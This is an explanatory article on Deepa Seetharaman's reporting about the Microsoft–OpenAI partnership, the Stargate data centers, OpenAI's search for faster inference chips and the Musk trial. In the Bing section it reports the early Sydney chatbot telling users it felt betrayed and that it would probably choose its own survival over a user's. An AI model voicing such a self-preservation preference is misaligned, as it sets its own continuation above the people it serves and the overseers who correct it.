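# Deepa Seetharaman's reporting on competition among AI companies and on the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership

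## Who is Deepa Seetharaman, and how are her stories about AI companies made?

Deepa Seetharaman is a technology correspondent for the news agency Reuters in San Francisco. She covers artificial intelligence, especially OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Before that she spent a decade at the Wall Street Journal. Her AI stories for both news organizations repeatedly cover OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, the competition among AI companies for money, chips and researchers, and how commercial pressure affects safety work.

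For most of that time neither OpenAI nor its main rival, Anthropic, had public shareholders, so neither had to publish accounts or explain its internal quarrels. A reporter on this beat learns mostly from people inside the companies. How good the stories are depends largely on what those people know, how honest they are, and how much she and her co-authors manage to check.

### Career

Seetharaman started at Reuters, where she covered the stock market, the auto industry and e-commerce, according to the National Press Foundation. In Detroit she wrote about carmakers and their unions. According to Talking Biz News, her reporting on the United Auto Workers' money troubles made her a 2012 finalist for a Gerald Loeb Award, an American prize for business journalism. She then moved to San Francisco to cover Amazon and eBay.

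Seetharaman joined the Wall Street Journal in March 2015 and became its lead reporter on Facebook, now Meta. Roush (2025), in *WSJ tech reporter Seetharaman departing*, mentions her stories on Instagram's effect on teenage girls and on how AI systems struggle with racist and hateful content. She therefore seems to have first written about AI as a fairly unreliable moderation tool, and only later as an industry. After Facebook, she covered technology and politics, then AI. During this time she won a George Polk Award for business reporting and a Loeb Award for beat reporting.

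On 30 April 2025, Seetharaman announced on Bluesky that she was leaving the Journal that day. The day before, she had posted her last big Journal story on the partnership, about the cooling relationship between OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella.

Seetharaman returned to Reuters some time between 30 April and 23 September 2025, but the exact date is not public. *Stargate to Build $500 Billion AI Data Centers*, by Timsina, Christy and Seetharaman, covered an OpenAI announcement of 23 September, with Seetharaman reporting from Abilene, Texas. A Wisconsin School of Business press release, *Reuters Tech Correspondent to Visit Campus as Fall Business Journalist in Residence* (2025), gives her new title on 17 October. She was still at Reuters a year later, when she, Raphael Satter and Jeff Horwitz wrote *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (2026).

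### Why the money matters so much

Seetharaman's stories are largely about deals, which are hard to understand without knowing that frontier labs always need more compute, meaning chips and the data centers that house and power them. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models (here OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI).

An AI company needs compute both to train a model and to run it. Training passes an enormous amount of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, using many thousands of chips at once. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference. Each answer costs far less than training, but the total grows with every question. During inference, a chip spends relatively more of its time fetching data from memory and less on arithmetic, so the best chip for training may not be the fastest for inference.

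When OpenAI and its partners announced five more sites for Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, SoftBank (2025) put the planned capacity at nearly 7 gigawatts and the investment at over $400 billion in three years. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI was already spending more than it earned. Rajan (2025), in *OpenAI's first-half revenue rises 16% to about $4.3 billion, The Information reports*, relayed a figure of $6.7 billion for research and development in the first half of 2025, well above revenue for the same period. A lab in that position has to keep raising outside money. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) describes fundraising as what decides who gets the chips, data centers and talent.

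Some of that money can come as computing time instead of cash. Suppose a cloud company, which rents out computing in its own data centers, agrees to invest $1 billion in a lab and supplies $600 million of that as computing time. The lab gets computing it would have had to rent anyway. The cloud company gets shares, and running the machines probably costs it less than the list price. An all-cash investment can work in much the same way if the lab spends the cash on the investor's cloud. Microsoft's early support for OpenAI was somewhat similar. Quartz, covering the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reported Nadella's testimony that Microsoft gave the young lab reduced prices on computing and expected promotional benefits in return.

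Chipmakers can also invest in their customers. In September 2025, Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would give Nvidia a stake and give OpenAI cash to buy advanced chips. Part of an investment like this returns to the investor as sales.

### Valuation, exclusivity and revenue share

A valuation is the total worth of a company implied by the price investors pay for some of its shares. In October 2025, Hu and Shah (2025) reported, citing one source, a sale of OpenAI stock that valued the company at $500 billion. OpenAI had authorized sales of a little over $10 billion, so trades in about one share in fifty set the value of the whole company. This was a secondary sale, in which existing holders such as employees sell their shares and keep the proceeds, so it raised OpenAI's valuation without bringing the company any cash.

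Valuations go out of date quickly, and old ones get mixed up with new ones. Quartz reports that OpenAI is worth more than $850 billion and that Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% is worth about $135 billion. But 27% of $850 billion is about $230 billion. The $135 billion figure fits OpenAI's $500 billion valuation from the previous October.

Microsoft had two forms of exclusivity, meaning contract terms that shut out other partners. It was once OpenAI's only supplier of compute, and it had the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's software tools through its Azure cloud platform, as a September 2025 Reuters story explained (reproduced in Slashdot's *Microsoft, OpenAI Reach Non-Binding Deal To Allow OpenAI To Restructure*). A lab with a single compute supplier can grow only as fast as that supplier builds capacity or allows exceptions, and if it also has a single outside seller, it must sell directly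 to customers who prefer another cloud.

A revenue share is the percentage of sales that one partner pays the other. At a rate of 10%, an AI lab pays its partner $10 of every $100 customers spend, whether or not the lab makes a profit on the sale. Shares in the lab, by contrast, pay off only if it becomes more valuable or hands out profits. Payments to partners also make sales figures harder to compare, because companies can count them differently. In Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), republished by Inside Retail, Seetharaman and Echo Wang explained that Anthropic counts as revenue everything its customers pay, including the part that goes to Amazon and Google, while OpenAI counts only what remains after it has paid Microsoft.

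### The nonprofit at the top

OpenAI's own structure complicated all of this. Its founders, among them Altman and Musk, set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary, and the rules capped how much investors could earn. Microsoft's money came in three main steps, which Quartz lists as follows:

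- 2019: $1 billion
- 2021: $2 billion
- 2023: $10 billion

(Shorter accounts, including the Reuters passage on Slashdot, often leave out the 2021 payment.)

By 2023 Microsoft had committed $13 billion to a company controlled by a charity's board. Whether that investment was ever compatible with the charity's control became a question for the courts. Musk testified that Microsoft's $10 billion investment convinced him OpenAI was abandoning its mission, and Nadella testified that Microsoft's motives had been commercial from the beginning. In 2025 OpenAI restructured, turning its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit kept about a quarter of it.

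### How the stories are sourced

On her Bluesky profile, Seetharaman asks people to contact her on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Much of this kind of reporting starts that way, with an employee, adviser or investor who will talk but won't be quoted by name. The reporter knows who the source is but describes them to readers only with a phrase such as "familiar with the matter".

Most of the stories also have several authors. *Anthropic v. OpenAI* has two bylined reporters, and Reuters credits three more at the end. Outsiders can't tell from a shared byline who obtained which fact, so "Seetharaman reported" nearly always refers to a team's work.

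Seetharaman's stories, at least those for Reuters, tell readers how many sources support a claim. The number can vary widely within one article, as it does in Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI is unsatisfied with some Nvidia chips and looking for alternatives* (2026), by Max A. Cherney, Krystal Hu and Seetharaman. Eight sources support the main claim, that OpenAI was unhappy with some Nvidia chips and had looked for others. Seven say the trouble was speed on certain tasks, such as writing software, and two describe talks with the chip startups Cerebras and Groq. Only one source supplies the estimate that the new hardware would cover about 10% of OpenAI's inference needs, and only one supports the claim that Nvidia's own deal with Groq ended OpenAI's talks with the startup. A reader who assumes that eight sources support the whole article will trust parts of it too much.

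How reporters describe their sources matters as well as how many they have. In September 2026, Satter, Horwitz and Seetharaman relied on two people "briefed on the matter". Someone who was briefed knows what the briefer chose to tell them, and may not have seen anything first-hand.

Documents are better evidence than anonymous sources of what a company's executives have told staff. For the claim that OpenAI considers Anthropic's revenue inflated, Seetharaman and Wang had two sources and an internal memo by OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, which Reuters reviewed. The memo shows that Dresser told staff this, but not that she was right about Anthropic's accounts.

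The reporters also ask the companies to comment, and the replies need careful reading. In the chip story, OpenAI said that it runs the vast majority of its inference on Nvidia hardware and that Nvidia offers the best performance per dollar. This doesn't really contradict the sources, who had complained about speed on particular tasks, because a chip can be the best value overall and still be too slow for some of the work. Nvidia's Jensen Huang did reject a report of tension, calling it "nonsense", though he was hardly a neutral party. Cerebras and Groq declined to comment, which isn't evidence either way.

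### What this can and cannot establish

This kind of reporting is most reliable about events. If four people who worked at a company say the chief executive gave a certain order in a certain week, he very probably did, especially if the company had the chance to object and didn't.

Motives are much harder to establish. People near an executive can repeat what he said and guess at why, but in print the guess may look a lot like an observation. Claims about what would otherwise have happened are even harder to establish. Seetharaman and Wang open their story with the idea that the AI boom might have come later without the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Four people told them that Altman rushed out a chatbot after hearing that Anthropic had one. But they also report that OpenAI officials were considering a March 2023 launch for a similar assistant. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022,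 so the rivalry may have brought the product forward by about four months, assuming OpenAI would have kept to the later date, which it might not have.

A count of sources also can't show how widely people hold a view. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, and seven unhappy ones could be one small team or part of a much larger group. They may not be independent, since seven people who sat in the same meeting are in some respects one source. Those who contact a reporter are also not a random sample. Some have a grievance, some want to advance a deal, and a few may simply think the public ought to know. The reporter can weigh all this because she knows their names, but readers have to trust that she and her editors have done so.

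Seetharaman seems well aware that many readers won't trust what they read. In an interview with PEN America while she worked at the Journal, she described people who have concluded that everyone is lying, and said she understood why they felt that way.

### The News Corp licence

The Journal discloses a conflict of interest in its coverage of OpenAI. Its owner, News Corp, has licensed content to OpenAI since May 2024, which might lead the paper to go easy on the company. Seetharaman's later Journal work doesn't seem to do so. Her September 2024 story about commercial pressure and safety and her April 2025 story about Altman and Nadella both appeared while the licence was in force, and OpenAI would hardly have chosen either subject. These stories are decent evidence that the deal didn't soften her published work, but they can't show whether other stories went unpursued.

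The two Reuters articles on Nvidia's chips and the Anthropic rivalry have no similar notice, at least in the versions other outlets republished, but there may still have been something to disclose.

### The main stories, by date

- 2023, Wall Street Journal: the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership
- September 2024, Wall Street Journal: commercial pressure and safety at OpenAI
- April 2025, Wall Street Journal: Altman and Nadella
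- 23 September 2025, Reuters: the Stargate data centers
- 2 February 2026, Reuters: OpenAI and Nvidia's chips
- 11 June 2026, Reuters: Anthropic and OpenAI
- 25 September 2026, Reuters: OpenAI's agents and a leak of user data

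## What did she report about the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership, and did it hold up?

Seetharaman's two main stories about the partnership appeared in the Journal in June 2023 and April 2025. In both, she and her co-authors reported that relations between the companies were worse than their chief executives admitted in public. Since then, Microsoft and OpenAI have announced new terms three times, and Musk's lawsuit has brought out internal emails and sworn testimony. These disclosures let readers check much of what the unnamed sources said, and most of it holds up. The main weakness is that the first story understated Microsoft's power inside OpenAI.

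### Two companies selling the same models

Tom Dotan and Seetharaman published *The Awkward Partnership Leading the AI Boom* on 13 June 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft and OpenAI Growing Tensions Center on Internal Competition*. ChatGPT was six months old. Both companies sold access to OpenAI's models, Microsoft through Azure and OpenAI directly. Some customers were confused when OpenAI's salespeople and the Azure team pitched them much the same thing on different days, according to BlockTempo, which ran a nearly complete Chinese version of the story. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and one of the few outsiders quoted by name, expected more trouble because both companies had to make money from similar products.

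Each company's dealings with third parties also created problems for the other. OpenAI supplied Salesforce, an old Microsoft rival, with technology for a tool that writes marketing emails. Microsoft raised fees for search engines that relied on Bing's results and wanted to add an AI chatbot. DuckDuckGo, one of those search engines, shut down its OpenAI-powered assistant a few weeks after announcing it. The Decoder wrote that the fees were the reason. In BlockTempo's version, Dotan and Seetharaman mention the fee increase and the shutdown together without saying that one caused the other.

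Microsoft researchers complained that they couldn't see how OpenAI's technology worked. A few teams had the code and the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but most employees had to treat the models "like they would any other outside vendor", according to the story as quoted by Gizmodo. Some staff also complained that Microsoft was spending less on its own AI.

Three years later, Nadella largely confirmed the complaint about spending when he testified at trial. GeekWire reported him saying that Microsoft could not manage two supercomputers, so it built one for OpenAI and left its own AI teams with less computing power. He called the decision a "one-way door".

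The complaint about access needs more qualification, because OpenAI had not shut Microsoft out. According to Piedmont Exedra's account of Nadella's testimony, Microsoft's contracts gave it OpenAI's "know-how", an exclusive licence to commercialize the technology (though OpenAI kept the right to do so too) and the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI. The researchers were probably still telling the truth about their own work, since a company can hold such rights while nearly all its staff never see the code.

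Dotan and Seetharaman put Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at 49%, a figure that is now out of date. When the companies announced their October 2025 agreement, OpenAI (2025) gave the stake as roughly 27%, or 32.5% without the effect of recent funding rounds. The older figure may have described a share of profits rather than ordinary ownership. Gizmodo described a deal in which Microsoft took a large part of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment, and then a further percentage up to a cap.

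### The warning about Bing

The most serious claim in the June 2023 story was about safety. In early 2023, Microsoft was about to add a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, using a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI hadn't yet released. People familiar with the matter told Dotan and Seetharaman that OpenAI's staff had advised Microsoft to go more slowly, saying that the model needed more training and that reducing its false or bizarre answers would take time.

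Microsoft had its own grievance about haste, because OpenAI had told it about ChatGPT only a few weeks before the release, while Microsoft was still working on Bing. Some Microsoft employees feared that ChatGPT would overshadow Bing, though others thought that watching the public use ChatGPT could help them improve Bing. Each company had some reason to think the other was rushing, but also a commercial reason to want the other to wait.

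Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users in February 2023. Within days, the chatbot was producing replies that sounded angry and frightened. Prakash (2023) wrote in Fortune that it told a Washington Post reporter it felt "betrayed and angry". TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* includes a reply in which it told another user that it would probably choose its own survival over the user's if it had to choose. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose of the New York Times, it called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot.

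Microsoft responded by limiting users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. According to *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post for early users, very long chats could confuse the model, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The limit was crude, but it targeted the long conversations in which the chatbot behaved worst.

Microsoft neither confirmed nor denied that OpenAI gave the warning, telling TheWrap that it "doesn't comment on rumors or speculation". On the day the story came out, Wired published an interview in which Nadella said Microsoft had done a lot of work on a "safety harness" before launch. He added that "we couldn't do all the alignment in the lab", according to an Ars Technica report reposted by HKCERT, a Hong Kong computer security centre. He was defending the launch of an unfinished product, which is consistent with somebody having told Microsoft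 that it was unfinished.

The account of the warning also calls for caution. The sources described it months after the chatbot had misbehaved, when anyone would have wanted credit for predicting the problem, and the story flattered OpenAI. Neither point makes the warning untrue, but no document confirming it has become public.

Evidence about an earlier test makes it more believable. On 23 November 2022, more than two months before the new Bing launched, a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had said "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) couldn't verify the exchange, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India since late 2020.

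A later New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz went further, reporting that Microsoft tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022 against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the companies' joint safety board, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft denied this at first and then confirmed it. The board was supposed to prevent such a test. Microsoft has written that the two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release, and that the board reviewed GPT-4.

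The India test and the early 2023 warning are separate events, but if Microsoft went ahead over OpenAI's objections once, it is plausible that it did so again a few months later.

### From the ouster to Suleyman

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023 and took him back within days. Nadella testified that he had no advance notice of the firing and was "pretty surprised", and he called the board's handling of it "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He offered Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman jobs at Microsoft, partly to keep them from starting a new company or joining a competitor.

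The episode looked like a high point of the friendship between the two chief executives. At their closest, Nadella texted Altman five or six times a day, according to the April 2025 Journal story, and TechSpot repeated the detail. But the episode also seems to have frightened Microsoft. Altman had been negotiating for more money that autumn, and Microsoft reconsidered after the firing, according to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, a newsletter article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Microsoft needed a second source of AI because OpenAI's board could remove the company's head without calling its largest investor.

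In March 2024 Microsoft made a deal worth about $650 million to hire Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff of his startup, Inflection. Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's DeepMind lab, took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded Inflection with Suleyman, was also a Microsoft director (Fortune, 2024). Hoffman had donated to OpenAI, invested in its for-profit company and sat on its nonprofit board, according to GeekWire's report of testimony by Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer.

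Observers disagreed at first about what the hiring meant. Semafor's *Microsoft’s star AI chief peers into OpenAI’s code, highlighting an unusual rivalry*, from June 2024, described relations at the top as healthy and expressed doubt that Microsoft was training anything on the scale of OpenAI's models. By October, the New York Times and the Journal were reporting strain over computing power, Suleyman's group and the size of Microsoft's stake in a restructured OpenAI. GeekWire reported that Microsoft declined to comment on those stories. Altman remained publicly optimistic.

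### "Drifting apart"

Seetharaman returned to the subject with Berber Jin and Keach Hagey on 29 April 2025. An Indian reprint of their story, *Altman and Nadella ignited the AI boom together, drift apart now* (Seetharaman, Jin and Hagey, 2025), opens with Altman's old description of the alliance as the "best partnership in tech" and then says it is "on the rocks". The reporters described disputes over how much compute Microsoft supplied, how much access OpenAI gave to its models, and whether OpenAI was close to AGI.

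The dispute over access was partly about timing, judging by an unnamed source in Windows Central's *Microsoft reportedly lacks the know-how to fully leverage OpenAI's tech*. OpenAI did not have to share a product until it was finished, and could decide fairly freely what "finished" meant. It could therefore deliver late enough that Microsoft could join the announcement but would struggle to build the same thing. OpenAI's people complained in turn that Microsoft kept asking for help with technology it already had and didn't know what questions to ask, and both sides' complaints could easily be true.

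Siegler, in *Hey Jealousy*, thought there was "not much new" in the story. That's fair for the parts about Suleyman and the quarrel over compute, which other reporters had already covered. The more useful part was Seetharaman and her colleagues' reminder that the two companies "still wield huge power over one another".

OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent for the restructuring. If Microsoft refused, OpenAI would have to keep raising enormous sums under a cap on returns that many investors disliked.

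Under the AGI clause in its original agreements, Microsoft had no rights to OpenAI technology after AGI. OpenAI's board had the power to decide when AGI had been reached, and declaring it would have cut Microsoft off from the newest models. But AGI is very hard to measure. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and people can argue for years about which work counts and who should do the comparing.

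In a February 2025 podcast interview, Nadella dismissed the idea of a company announcing its own AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Many researchers would agree with him, but he also had a large financial stake in the question. Fortune (2025) noted that Microsoft was reportedly worried OpenAI would use a high-scoring model as an excuse to declare AGI early. An early declaration would almost certainly have led to a court case, so the AGI clause was probably more useful to OpenAI as a threat than it would have been if invoked.

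The dispute grew worse after Seetharaman left the Journal. In June 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get* (Jin, 2025) reported that Microsoft was "fighting hard" to keep its access after AGI. Another Journal report that month, summarized by Quartz, said OpenAI was trying to keep Microsoft from getting the technology of Windsurf, a coding startup OpenAI was buying. The companies said jointly that talks were continuing and that the partnership was productive.

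### What the contracts show

The published terms show what each side gave up. In the table, an API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model, and a right of first refusal gave Microsoft the chance to supply new computing capacity before OpenAI took it from anyone else.

| | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stake** | "Major investor", no percentage given | Roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion | Still a major shareholder |
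| **Exclusivity** | API only on Azure; right of first refusal on new compute | API only on Azure until AGI; no right of first refusal | None; products normally ship first on Azure, but any cloud can sell them |
| **Model rights** | Through 2030 | Exclusive; through 2032, including models after AGI | Non-exclusive; through 2032 |
| **Revenue share** | Both companies pay, through 2030 | OpenAI pays until a panel verifies AGI | Only OpenAI pays, through 2030, up to a total cap |
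| **Role of AGI** | OpenAI's board can cut off newer technology | Independent experts must verify AGI | No longer affects payments; clause removed |

Microsoft announced the January 2025 terms as a continuation of the partnership on the day it joined Stargate as a partner. But the terms reduced Microsoft's control over OpenAI's compute by letting OpenAI build its own capacity, mainly for research and training, and use other suppliers if Microsoft declined to supply it. This supports the reporting three months later that compute was a source of tension.

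In October 2025 Microsoft agreed to the restructuring, giving up its power to block it. In return, Microsoft got the stake, the longer model rights, a commitment from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and an end to the cap on its investment returns. OpenAI got its new structure and could now buy compute elsewhere without asking Microsoft first.

OpenAI also gave up most of the power it had from being able to declare that AGI had arrived. Its board could still do so, but an independent panel had to agree, and even then Microsoft would keep the models until 2032. Microsoft would lose the exclusive API, future revenue payments and access to what the agreement called research, meaning the confidential methods behind the models. The agreement treats these methods separately from what Microsoft may keep (weights, architecture and several types of code), which looks like an attempt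 to settle the quarrels over access.

Exclusivity lasted only six more months. In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and its cloud division became the only outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. Directions on Microsoft (2026) recalled that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal but didn't sue. In a public joint statement on 27 February, Microsoft and OpenAI said nothing had changed, including the definition of AGI and the process for recognizing it (OpenAI, 2026). They said Azure remained the exclusive home of "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory between requests. Agents usually need such memory, so the wording left Amazon some room to offer them.

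On 27 April, Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms after all. Microsoft gave up exclusivity, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft became "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so an AGI declaration could no longer stop them. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of sales when it resold OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). The Information reported that OpenAI's remaining payments are capped at $38 billion.

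Seetharaman, Jin and Hagey were right that each company still had a strong hold on the other, but within a year of their story, Microsoft had traded away its veto and OpenAI had traded away the AGI clause. "Drifting apart" was right about exclusivity, but it describes the companies' financial ties less well. Microsoft owns more than a quarter of OpenAI, and OpenAI has promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services, so the companies will be tied together for years.

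### What came out at the trial

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for abandoning the nonprofit's mission, and Microsoft for helping them do it. The trial ran in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. The most revealing exhibit for readers of Seetharaman's stories is an email Nadella wrote in April 2022, as Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion. GeekWire reported that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on the young Microsoft for its personal computers' software, and Microsoft ended up with the better business.

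That was seven months before ChatGPT and well before Altman's firing. The email suggests that Nadella saw the danger of depending on OpenAI early on and invested anyway, because building an alternative would have been slow. Scott had told Microsoft's board much the same in 2019, writing that without OpenAI the company faced "gaps in experience and talent". The April 2025 story can instead leave the impression of a close friendship that later cooled.

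The testimony also complicates the June 2023 story's description of Microsoft as a partner with influence but no control. Michael Wetter, who works on Microsoft's acquisitions and investments, acknowledged that Microsoft had at one point supplied 98% of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit company and held effective approval rights over its major transactions. He added that Microsoft had never refused a request. That is some evidence against control, though OpenAI may have asked only for things it expected Microsoft to approve.

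Nadella also had a say in who joined OpenAI's board after the ouster. He objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later got a seat. Nadella said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore his advice.

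His broader defence was that Microsoft took a risk nobody else would take. He testified that Microsoft could have lost the money, and that the partnership had instead produced useful products and "one of the largest nonprofits in the world". Musk's lawyer got him to concede that he knew of no full-time employees at that nonprofit before March 2026, and of no grants it had made. The lawyer also took him through a January 2023 memo in which Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, projected a $92 billion return on the $13 billion investment. Investors usually want a large payoff when they might lose everything, so a projected sevenfold return is consistent with a risky investment, but it makes the investment hard to describe as generosity.

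On 18 May 2026, after about two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, while Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft welcomed the decision in a statement. Because the claims against OpenAI were filed too late, the jury never had to decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI betray its mission (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

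## How did she describe the contest for money, chips and researchers?

Once OpenAI could buy compute from companies other than Microsoft, it had to find suppliers and the money to pay them. Seetharaman and her co-authors reported on that search from January 2025 to the summer of 2026. They wrote in detail about chips, data centers and OpenAI's finances, but much less about how the labs recruit researchers.

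### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, Altman, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son and Oracle's Larry Ellison announced Stargate at the White House, a joint venture that would build data centers for OpenAI. The partners committed $100 billion and said they planned to invest up to $500 billion over four years.

Seetharaman and Tom Dotan covered the announcement for the Journal in a story that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. They called key parts of the plan vague, and people familiar with it told them that the $100 billion included projects the companies had already started under President Biden. The partners didn't say how much cash each would contribute. Oracle had about $11 billion in cash and marketable securities, SoftBank had roughly $30 billion, and OpenAI was losing money. Excluding MGX, a fund backed by the United Arab Emirates, the partners' combined cash would have covered less than half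 of the first $100 billion. SoftBank planned to borrow from outside lenders.

According to a later Journal report, summarized in Quartz's *OpenAI’s $500 billion ‘Stargate’ project faces setbacks*, SoftBank and OpenAI had not completed a single data center deal for Stargate and had sharply reduced their near-term plans.

OpenAI executives told Seetharaman and Wang that by September 2025 the name Stargate had come to cover almost everything the company did with chips and data centers, including projects that began months before the White House announcement. In a press release that month, SoftBank said the new sites put Stargate "ahead of schedule". That claim is hard to assess, because the broader definition added projects to Stargate's total, which could put it ahead of schedule without faster construction. Stargate was also building on a large scale. Its main site in Abilene, Texas, covers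 1,100 acres and employed thousands of construction workers.

The same story explains how OpenAI hoped to pay for it all. A new data center was worth roughly $50 billion, including about $15 billion for land, buildings and standard equipment. Most of the rest presumably went to chips, which are harder to borrow against because nobody knows how long they will stay useful, so OpenAI wanted to lease them. One person familiar with the matter said leasing could save 10–15%, which on $35 billion of chips would be about $3.5 billion to $5 billion.

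OpenAI also planned to use the first $10 billion of Nvidia's promised investment to raise more money. Companies without a strong credit rating usually pay more to borrow, and executives said having Nvidia as a shareholder gave lenders confidence. OpenAI was therefore relying on Nvidia for chips and, to some extent, for its ability to borrow.

### Why OpenAI wanted other chips

People had expected the Nvidia investment to close within weeks, but it was still under negotiation on 2 February 2026, when Cherney, Hu and Seetharaman reported that OpenAI was unhappy with some of Nvidia's chips. OpenAI had meanwhile made deals with AMD and others. A Reuters source said OpenAI's changing product plans had altered the kind of computing it needed, which had slowed the talks.

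The complaint was about speed during inference, which is limited mostly by memory. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, each about the length of a short word. To produce each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If the weights take up 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 5,000 gigabytes per second, the chip can read them only 50 times a second. Without the tricks engineers use to speed this up, a user gets at most 50 tokens a second, no matter how fast the chip does arithmetic. Training is less affected because the chip can process a lot of text each time it reads the weights.

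Chips from Nvidia and AMD keep most of this data in memory outside the processor. OpenAI looked at companies that put large amounts of a faster memory, called SRAM, on the same piece of silicon as the processor. The data then travels a much shorter distance. But SRAM is expensive and takes up a lot of room, so a large model may have to be spread over many chips.

An Nvidia chip can serve many users each time it reads a model's weights, which makes each answer cheap but no faster.

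The delay hardly matters to someone asking ChatGPT for a recipe, but it adds up in a coding product, which reads a file, changes it, runs a test, reads the result and tries again. A job with 60 steps of ten seconds each takes ten minutes. Hardware three times as fast would cut that to a little over three minutes, if running the model accounts for all of the delay. One source said the problem had become especially visible in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and one said that staff blamed Nvidia's hardware for some of Codex's weakness.

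Altman had said something similar on the record on 30 January, when he told reporters that coding customers would "put a big premium on speed" and that speed mattered less to casual ChatGPT users. Speed seems to have been a fairly new priority. Four months earlier, executives had told Seetharaman and Wang that quick responses were less critical for Stargate because most of the work involved reasoning tasks.

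Competition probably made the problem more urgent. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini rely more heavily on chips designed by Google, which can have an advantage in inference. But Reuters gave no measurements comparing the products, and staff at a company whose product is behind have an obvious reason to blame a supplier, so it isn't clear how much of Codex's trouble came from the hardware.

The estimate that new hardware would cover about 10% of OpenAI's inference needs referred to a future goal and excluded training, where Nvidia remained dominant. If inference took up half of OpenAI's compute, the new chips would supply about 5% of the total. Even without that business, Nvidia would still be OpenAI's main supplier by a wide margin. The larger risk for Nvidia was that other customers might make the same choice, and Reuters reported that OpenAI wasn't the only company looking for alternatives.

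### Cerebras and Groq

Nvidia seems to have taken the threat seriously. It approached Cerebras and Groq, two startups that make chips with a lot of SRAM, about buying the companies. Cerebras declined and signed a deal with OpenAI, announced in January 2026.

Groq had been in talks to supply OpenAI with computing power, and investors were interested in funding Groq at a valuation of about $14 billion. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology for $20 billion in cash and hired away its chip designers. The licence was non-exclusive, so in principle Groq could have licensed the same technology to OpenAI. But without its designers, Groq turned to selling cloud software, and one source said its talks with OpenAI ended. Nvidia said only that Groq's technology was highly complementary to its own plans.

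In response to the story, Nvidia said customers chose its chips for inference because they offered the best performance and total cost "at scale". Altman replied on X the same day, as Gallagher reported in *OpenAI’s Altman Says Nvidia Makes the Best AI Chips in the World* (2026). He said OpenAI hoped to be "a gigantic customer for a very long time" and that he didn't understand "where all this insanity is coming from". Neither Nvidia nor Altman denied that OpenAI had looked for chips elsewhere, and Altman could hardly have done so after signing with Cerebras. The story has good evidence that OpenAI wanted faster chips, but weaker evidence that this had damaged its relations with Nvidia.

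### OpenAI's rising valuation

OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $500 billion in about 20 months. The Journal reported some of the deals early, though not all of its reports can be credited to Seetharaman. In September 2023 the Journal said employees might sell shares at a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly exploring share sale on an up to $90B valuation* (2023). The sale closed the following February at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

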